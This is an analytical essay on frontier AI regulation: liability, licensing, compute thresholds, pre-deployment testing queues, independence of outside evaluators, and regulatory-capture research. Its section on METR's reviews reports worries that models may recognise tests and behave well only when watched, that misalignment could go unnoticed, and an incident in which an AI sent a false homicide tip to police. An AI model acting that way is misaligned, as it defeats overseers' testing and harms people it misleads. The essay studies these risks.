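On financial grounds alone, a company with $10 billion would not take the precaution, because it would spend $150 million to save $50 million. A company with $50 billion would take it only if victims were likely to win in court. A company with $100 billion would take it whether or not they were likely to win.

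A company's value before a disaster may also overstate what the victims could collect. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation largely reflects hopes of future profit, and those hopes might disappear if an Anthropic model caused a disaster.

Small developers have the least to lose, so liability gives them the weakest reason to be careful. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect them by relying on existing law. A coverage threshold also exempts them from the safety rules, and that exemption is safe only if developers below the threshold cannot build models capable of causing a very large disaster.

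Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that had to cover the whole $100 billion would charge more to a company that refused the precaution. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters on which to base a price, and $100 billion is a lot for them to cover. A regulator could instead require the precaution, but it would have to know that the precaution works, because otherwise every company would spend $150 million a year for nothing.

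### Do companies have reason enough to be careful?

Companies have other reasons to avoid a disaster. Customers may leave, employees may resign, and legislators may respond with harsh laws. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and gave up their self-driving businesses. But they also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, so in this example the market rewarded caution with a regulator's help.

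Their other examples are less encouraging. Competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants more dangerous until regulation forced owners to bear the cost. They also think social media companies have neglected safety, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Frontier AI has some of both problems. Customers will complain and may switch to a competitor if a model deletes their files, but they have much less reason to leave if a stranger uses the same model to attack somebody else.

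Some companies voluntarily take precautions against such attacks. Under OpenAI's safety framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. However, OpenAI chose this threshold and can change it.

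Voluntary caution also works only if every company that can build a dangerous model practices it. If each of five developers independently has a 95% chance of taking enough care in a given year, the chance that all five do is only 77%. Competition could lower that chance further. The companies' own incentives therefore protect customers better than they protect everyone else.

### From a danger to a particular rule

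Amodei's June essay argues that the danger justifies binding regulation, but evidence of a danger does not show that a given rule would reduce it.

The Zero Energy tests ran with safeguards off, so they measured what the models could do but not how much good the safeguards would have done. To judge a law that required safeguards, evaluators would have to repeat the tests with the safeguards on while skilled people tried to get around them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress of frontier models as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks, advice they can follow without any law on AI developers.

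According to the NCSC, attackers in the autumn were using widely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Stricter rules on new American frontier models would not have removed the open-weight models already in circulation. A duty to check customers' identities might have stopped some of the resellers.

Pre-deployment testing could give defenders time. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licensing, accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders an advantage if officials did it well. A 30-day delay would help a software company that can fix its flaws in a week, but would do little for a school that has not updated its computers in years.

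## Would the proposed rules work?

Someone can accept that frontier AI is dangerous and that existing law leaves gaps, yet still oppose a new rule because they think it wouldn't make anyone safer. This objection is stronger against some rules than others, because licences, computation thresholds and tests fail for different reasons.

### Licensing when training gets cheap

Licensing is supposed to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands by letting only approved companies build them. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor argued, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that this could not work for long. A malicious developer would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to find unlicensed training by watching data centres. That is practical while training a dangerous model takes a huge number of chips, but it gets harder as fewer chips are needed.

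Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence was the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition system of a given quality became 44 times cheaper, with the cost halving about every 15 months. Training Falcon, then one of the best open models, took 384 chips and 60 days. They put the cost below $1 million, though the rental prices they cite give a range of about $800,000 to $2.3 million. Even at the higher figure, far more organisations could afford to train such a model than a regulator could watch. They concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

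If costs keep falling at the image-recognition rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today will cost $1.4 million in about eight and a half years. If they fall threefold a year, the same drop will take a little over four years. Even the shorter period is longer than some supporters of regulation are asking for. Amodei, for example, wanted an extra year or two. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it, for example to repair vulnerable software or learn to control AI agents.

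The argument also concerns a fixed level of ability, but the frontier keeps moving. A licensing agency could keep controlling the newest and most expensive models as older ones became cheap. Licensing is therefore better suited to a danger that arises only at the frontier, such as an AI that can run most AI research by itself. It is less suited to dangers like competent help with a biological weapon, which require only a fixed level of ability that almost anyone will eventually be able to afford.

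Narayanan and Kapoor add that licensing could make AI riskier by concentrating the market further. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, the same person may be rejected everywhere. The market is already concentrated, so how much licensing would add to these problems depends on how many developers it would shut out.

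Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July that the Trump administration had ruled out licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, is therefore unlikely to become law while Trump can veto it.

### What a computation threshold measures

Legislators use training computation to decide which models to cover because a developer can estimate it before training starts. One method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 25,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in 116 days. The other method starts from the model's design:

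training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold in the state laws. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

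A developer near the compute threshold has some room to argue about whether a model crosses it. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula for training compute. Chips can also run faster by using less precise numbers, but each operation then does less. A law has to specify whether failed runs count, and whether to include the compute another model used to generate some of the training data.

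A more serious problem is that the number of operations used to train a model may be a poor guide to what it can do. Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

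Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under the state laws. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But the duty to report on each new frontier model would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold, and a company as efficient as Anthropic that never trained a model above it would have no duties under these laws.

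The threshold also covers less each year as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with a third of that. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities.

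Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. On 30 November Sacks objected that 10²⁵ was about a hundredth of what leading models used and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold, which weakens his first point but strengthens his second. If leading models need so little computation, a start-up may soon be able to train a capable one for tens of millions of dollars, and the threshold would cover it.

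A revenue test like the one in Anthropic's June plan would exempt that start-up even if its model were dangerous. No pair of thresholds can cover every dangerous model and exempt every small company once small companies can build dangerous models.

### Other ways to draw the line

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a given limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

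A developer could not avoid a limit on loss by finding a more efficient method, because loss measures the result of training rather than the effort. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack a network.

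A law could instead refer directly to what a model can do. That would suit the purpose best, but it requires good tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing the whole company instead of a single model. Each company would log the chip-hours of everything it ran, and auditors would check what share went to making models more capable. In their example, a company that slows down cuts this share from 66% to 20%. They argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all chip time, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000 of them. At the rate used above, those chips could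 complete a run of 10²⁶ operations every seven weeks. The audit could therefore show whether a company had broadly slowed down, but it might miss a secret model.

### Queues and the race with China

Pre-deployment testing is supposed to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Sacks fears that American companies would have to queue for approval, and he warned in June that overregulation could end the country's six-to-nine-month lead over China, according to Fox Business.

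Queueing theory gives this fear some support. Suppose an agency has one testing team, which takes a month per model on average, and that models arrive at random and some take longer than others. If six models arrive a year, developers wait an average of two months for a result. If ten arrive, the average wait is six months, even though the team can test twelve a year. An agency that seemed to have enough staff could therefore use up the whole lead. A second team would cut the six months to about five weeks, and its salaries would be tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model.

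Legislators could also set a deadline for the agency's review, like the 60 days that the FDA had under the 1938 drug law. But a dangerous model could then go on sale because the agency was late. A 30-day limit would shorten the American lead in released models by at most a month, and the lead over Chinese companies that train on the output of American models would probably shrink by less.

### What METR's reviews could establish

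METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has produced the best public record of what outside reviewers can find out. It reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different levels of access.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. It judged that they were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass them.

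Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, not on evidence that Anthropic's safeguards or training were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

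Reviewers may think a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm. That reason gets weaker as models improve, and reviewers will need a different one to call a more capable model safe.

The other two reviews concerned the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

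METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

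Good reviewers can therefore catch errors and publish their disagreement, but they can't yet certify that a frontier model is safe. How well the rules work would then depend heavily on who has to prove what. A developer that had to rule out misalignment before release might not be able to release any frontier model, while a government that had to prove a catastrophe was imminent could block almost none. Anthropic's October draft took the second approach. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

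Tests can also pass dangerous models and fail safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of these but also fails 10% of the safe ones. It would block 30 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. If models learned to recognise the test and it caught only 20% of the dangerous ones, it would block 10 of them and still block 95 safe ones. A test can therefore lose most of its value while burdening developers as much as before.

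### Who would do the testing?

The heads of the leading companies want different kinds of regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's proposed federal agency, which could block releases from its first day, with Hassabis's proposed industry-funded body, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under his proposal, a forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

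Two other proposals rely on private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, suggest that the government specify the results it wants and license private firms to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Dean Ball would make the arrangement voluntary. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

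| Design | Who chooses the tester? | What does a company lose by refusing? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The government | The right to release its model | Expertise is scarce and expensive |
| Industry body, like FINRA | The body, under federal oversight | Nothing at first, possibly market access later | The industry pays for its own supervision |
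| Licensed private regulators | The company, from a government list | The right to operate | Regulators may compete by being lenient |
| Voluntary certification | The company, from a government list | Protection from some lawsuits | A reckless company can stay out |
| Evaluators whom a company invites in | The company | Some of its reputation | The company can end the arrangement |

An agency would have the most authority, but it would have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. The FAA has dealt with a similar hiring problem by letting manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded that this delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight.

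FINRA charges its members fees, and a stockbroking firm that it expels can no longer sell securities to the public. An AI body funded by member fees could afford better experts than a government agency. But it would not have FINRA's power to shut firms out of the market until reviews became compulsory, which Sacks opposes.

Competition among private regulators might produce cheaper and better tests, but a company could also pick the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage investments whose issuers paid them. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad test, but they would only have to judge a few regulators instead of every model.

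Whether Ball's proposal works depends on what the public gets for giving up the right to bring some lawsuits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told AI companies in September to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability. If the certificate meant little, victims would lose their claims without gaining any safety. The trade is better for the largest disasters, because a developer couldn't pay for those anyway.

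Any of these designs could favour the leading companies. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. A government agency could test a small company's model for free, but a private regulator would probably charge a fee, and much of it would be the same for customers of any size.

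*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October the federal government was mostly relying on companies to regulate themselves. Then Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and the White House said that reporting such incidents was "not optional". But a company can only report the incidents it notices, and it may be tempted to keep quiet about some of those unless outsiders can check.

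### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the companies, but Karpf expects the evaluators' pay to undermine their independence. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay around $400,000. Karpf argues that evaluators with the same skills will eventually apply to work there if they earn a fifth of that. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

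*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic. Sacks, who opposes the kind of regulation Karpf wants, has also questioned METR's independence.

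METR's record is better than these criticisms suggest. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning line. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because its findings did not oblige Anthropic to change its plans. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Having several evaluators would make it harder for the company to quietly drop a critical one, but none of them could stop a release.

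Companies can also share more than Anthropic allowed METR to publish in November. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Legislation could fix much of what Karpf objects to. It could require companies to admit evaluators. It could also pay evaluators from a levy on the industry and stop them from taking a job with a company they had just reviewed. After Enron, Congress similarly set up a board to inspect auditing firms and made some auditors wait a year before taking senior finance jobs with a client. Karpf's argument is therefore a reason to doubt voluntary evaluation, but it also supports a law with real penalties.

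### When a useless rule also protects incumbents

A rule that prevents none of the remaining harm still costs money and may still shut out competitors, so it is the worst case under both objections. In the starting case of the simple accounting, such a rule (*e* = 0) would cause a net loss of $0.7 billion a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that dependence on a few models makes AI riskier, *e* could be negative. At −0.05, the loss would be $0.95 billion a year.

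A licence could come close to this case if malicious developers ignored it and honest start-ups could not afford it. A disclosure law might also prevent very little harm, but it would waste much less money and damage competition less.

How well a rule has to work therefore depends on whom it burdens. In the starting case, it must prevent 14% of the remaining harm to break even. If it spared small companies and did no damage to competition, 2% would be enough. A fairly weak test could therefore be worth requiring from OpenAI and Google but might do more harm than good if start-ups also had to pay for it.

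But exempting small companies also reduces the rules' benefit if one of those companies can train a dangerous model, which seems to be getting easier, judging by Anthropic's figures. The government could instead apply the rules to such a company and pay for the test, though the company would still have to wait for the result.

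## What does research on regulatory capture say about each objection?

A rule that costs a lot and prevents nothing can still benefit a company by protecting it from competitors. Economists and political scientists have studied how companies obtain such rules for more than fifty years, and opponents of AI regulation often cite their work. But much of that work, especially the more recent research, is about companies that weaken or block rules.

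### Why an industry might want rules

Economists had mostly assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued instead that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", and that both the content of the rules and the way officials apply them mainly serve the companies they cover. People now treat his article as the founding text on regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it.

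In Stigler's account, industries seek benefits that only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and control over who may enter the market. They often succeed because each company has a lot at stake and each customer has little. In the small market of the entry model, a $50 million compliance cost left two companies earning about $41 million each instead of $0.4 million, and cost their customers $145 million. Either remaining company could spend $30 million lobbying for the rule and still come out ahead. If there are a million customers, each loses $145, and few would spend a day opposing the rule to avoid that loss.

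In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more trucks on farms tended to allow heavier loads, so the railroads, the established industry, did not always get the limits they wanted.

Stigler also allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018). His claim about what happens "as a rule" goes well beyond his evidence. An essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary, published in the University of Chicago Stigler Center's magazine ProMarket, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives that claim as the main example.

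### Competing groups and strange allies

Sam Peltzman, whose study of the 1962 drug law appears above, turned Stigler's idea into a more general model in 1976. A politician who sets a price wants support from the industry, which likes high prices, and from its customers, who don't. Suppose that the price exceeds cost by *m* dollars and that the industry's profit is *m*(10 − *m*) million dollars. The politician gains one unit of support for each million dollars of profit and loses *w* units for each dollar on the price. Total support is then

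*m*(10 − *m*) − *wm*

and is highest when *m* = 5 − *w*/2. The figures are illustrative.

| How much customers react, *w* | Price above cost, *m* | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $25m |
| 4 | $3 | $21m |
| 8 | $1 | $9m |
| 10 | $0 | $0 |

A regulated industry gets the full monopoly price only if customers don't react at all. Frontier AI gets a lot of public attention, which should limit what its companies can extract from legislators. But few voters will follow an argument over whether a threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, so companies may have more influence over the details of a law than over whether it passes.

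Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, modelled the contest between pressure groups in 1983. In his model, a policy that wastes a lot gives the losers more reason to fight it and leaves less for the winners to share. Other things being equal, a rule whose benefits exceed its costs therefore has a better chance of being adopted than one that only moves money from one group to another. That should help a safety rule that works, but the future victims of a cyberattack don't know who they are, so they are unlikely to organise to support it.

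The same year, Bruce Yandle described an alliance between "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable reason for laws that benefited both groups.

In the AI version of the "bootleggers and Baptists" story, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from the rules. The story can explain why a bad law gets respectable support, but it doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. A legislator who found a bootlegger in the coalition would still have to decide that separately.

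Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field distinguished a broad meaning of capture, in which special interests influence any kind of government intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The United States has no agency with general power over frontier models, so most current claims of capture in AI are about legislators and the White House and fit only the broad meaning.

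### What would prove capture?

Dal Bó also concluded that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was "scarce". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out to improve that evidence. They complain that observers treat capture as the explanation for almost any regulatory failure. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

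Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself", in the definition quoted by New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Carpenter turned this into a standard of proof with three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest required, in terms that others can test and dispute;
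2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The first part is often the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket starting from the aims of laws that Congress has passed and courts have upheld. Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI.

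Showing that a company gained from a law does not meet this standard. Thomas found that the 1962 drug law hurt small companies and left the largest ones better off. Carpenter and Moss list that study among those that infer too much from correlations, since the largest companies may have gained from a law they never sought. The finding is still good evidence that approval rules can hurt small companies, but it is poor evidence about why Congress passed the law.

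A captured rule may also be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call capture "weak" if the rule does less good than it should but still has a net benefit, and "strong" if the rule does net harm. In the starting case of the simple accounting, a rule that prevented 20% of the remaining harm had a net benefit of $0.3 billion a year. If lobbying cut that share to 15%, the net benefit would fall to $0.05 billion, which is weak capture. At 10%, the rule would do $0.2 billion of net harm, which is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and think only strong capture justifies abolishing a system of regulation.

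### Capture that weakens rules

Corrosive capture weakens or removes regulation. Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure for less regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure for more. Older regulators such as the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled prices and entry in one industry, and a company could profit from those controls. Health, safety and environmental rules mostly impose costs on many industries at once, so companies usually want fewer of them. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thinks this change has made the word "capture" obsolete, but Moss and Carpenter keep it and define it more broadly.

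In the entry model, a rule that is cheap to comply with drives none of the leading AI companies out and only lowers their profits. Combined with this result, Stigler's reasoning also predicts that companies that care only about profit would oppose cheap rules at the frontier.

Anthropic's support for cheap disclosure laws needs an explanation other than keeping out competitors. The company may believe the danger is real, or it may want customers to trust it. It may also welcome a weak rule in the hope of avoiding a stricter one, which was part of Olney's advice to the railroads. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and would protect the railroads from harsher laws.

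Companies can also influence regulators without offering them anything. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for well-funded participants submitting so much technical material that others cannot keep up. Regulators of a complicated industry also depend on companies for facts. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that these regulators' decisions may then favour the industry even if they are trying to serve the public, and that such regulation can still be better than a ban or no regulation.

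Under cultural capture, regulators come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public. James Kwak, who developed the idea from the example of the financial industry, attributes this to shared identity, social status and personal relationships. Karpf's worry that evaluators might one day want a job at Anthropic is partly about money, which is a simpler motive. But an evaluator who never wanted such a job could still absorb the company's assumptions by working there every day.

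### What experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, was the first detailed study of capture in AI policy. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked what AI companies wanted and how the companies tried to get it.

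Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that companies were not yet trying to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors, because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other said that it made no sense to worry about regulatory barriers to entry when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

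The first of those reasons no longer holds, because Anthropic and OpenAI now bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. The second is consistent with the entry model's result for the frontier, but not with its result for smaller markets.

A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does. That could burden its competitors even if the standard were low.

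The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, more than any other form of influence, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Agenda-setting means deciding which problems officials discuss, for example by telling them that any regulation would mean losing the "AI arms race" with China. The experts mentioned influence through personal status in seven interviews. One researcher described executives who dismissed outside critics as people who had never built anything and so did not understand the technology.

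The sample is small, and Wei and colleagues did not choose it at random. People at advocacy groups may also worry more about weak rules than company employees would. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and the researchers warn against citing their work as proof of capture. The public interest was hard to define here too, as the interviews produced 14 different goals for regulation.

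### What the news reports contain

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used more evidence but a looser definition of capture. They listed 27 ways companies gain influence (including lobbying, political donations, sponsored research and hiring former officials) and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the team's experts had made while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

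The ten most common methods involved public debate, direct influence on policy, or breaking and stretching existing law. None involved pressure on other companies, a category that includes a dominant company setting standards for everyone else. When the articles reported a justification, the most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15), both of which are arguments for less regulation.

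The count is much less reliable than it looks. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently, and in 35 they agreed on none of the methods. They then settled their differences by discussion. Many items would also fail Carpenter's standard, because a company that exaggerates what its product can do, or ignores copyright law, has not necessarily changed any policy. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show what caused any regulatory outcome, yet they call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what the articles can support.

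### Evidence in public comments

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a binding rule, which gives researchers a written record of what companies tell the agencies. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short and duplicate comments, then used language models to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

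Business comments contained less technical evidence than other comments, though they would be expected to contain more if companies were overwhelming regulators with it. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. More than half of all citations to a commenter's own work came from 38 commenters, who included companies, universities and advocacy groups.

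Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This correction is useful but narrow, because Wagner's theory concerns the volume of material, and comparing comments of equal length leaves volume out. The researchers also excluded reports attached to the comments, and they could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. A company with good access to officials may not need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

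Earlier research on other industries found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. But in a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time.

### Safety as a reason for rules and against them

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf warns that the industry could capture safety rules and turn them to its own advantage. Dickinson, who cites him in another 2025 paper, goes further and treats the risk of capture as a reason to pass hardly any laws specific to AI.

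In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. According to Tran and colleagues, the paper shows how technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a company might publish its own test for dangerous abilities, pass it, and tell legislators that a law is unnecessary.

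Both arguments describe something that could happen without measuring how often it does. They can also fit the same conduct. If Anthropic publishes a safety framework and supports a law that requires one, a critic who follows Metcalf may see an attempt to burden its rivals, while one who follows Yew and Judge may see an attempt to keep the law as mild as the company's existing policy. To tell which critic is right, one has to look at what the law requires and whom it covers.

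### How often do technology companies ask for barriers?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central government regulator for AI, partly because of the risk of capture. But he observes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He thinks they have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He cites the example of Amazon, which Lina Khan describes as having grown by staying clear of antitrust law.

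Ball doesn't count lobbying campaigns, and he made his observation before Anthropic's draft bill. The observation is also in some tension with Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, though Altman wanted to spare smaller companies. It fits the interviews and the news reports as a description of the industry's usual behaviour, but it can't establish what a particular company wants in 2026.

Ball is more concerned about capture by other industries. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom have influence in Washington and the states. If one agency could block AI products, each of these groups could concentrate its pressure on that agency. They might demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule would benefit incumbent law firms and hospitals at the expense of AI developers, including Anthropic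 and OpenAI. A coverage threshold would not help much, because the rule could still do damage if it applied only to the largest developers.

### Two cases

California's SB 53 is a good test of the claim that a safety law shuts out rivals. In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed it, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

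Carpenter's approach lets us define the public interest by the law's own aim, which is to make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Showing capture then requires evidence that policy moved away from this aim in a way that kept competitors out. Most of the evidence is against this. The law does not cover most start-ups, its duties for small frontier developers cost little to meet, and the late amendments spared more companies the heavier duties. Legislators also dropped the independent audits, which weakened the law but made it less of a barrier to competitors.

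Anthropic did act, by publicly endorsing the bill. But an endorsement does not show that the company shaped the text, and the Assembly's analysis attributes the late changes to the concerns of the bill's opponents. The law may favour Anthropic slightly, since it already published most of what the law requires. The charge of exclusion fails at the second part of the standard, so there is no need to consider intent.

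Anthropic's own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October, is a harder case. Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published in September, that large companies had no need to capture AI rules because they had originated them. This description fits the draft better than it fits SB 53, because Anthropic circulated the text itself. The draft's lower computation threshold could reach smaller developers. But the draft would also give the government less power to block a model than the FRONTIER Act would, which favours developers of all sizes. It is still only a draft, so it has not changed policy in either direction.

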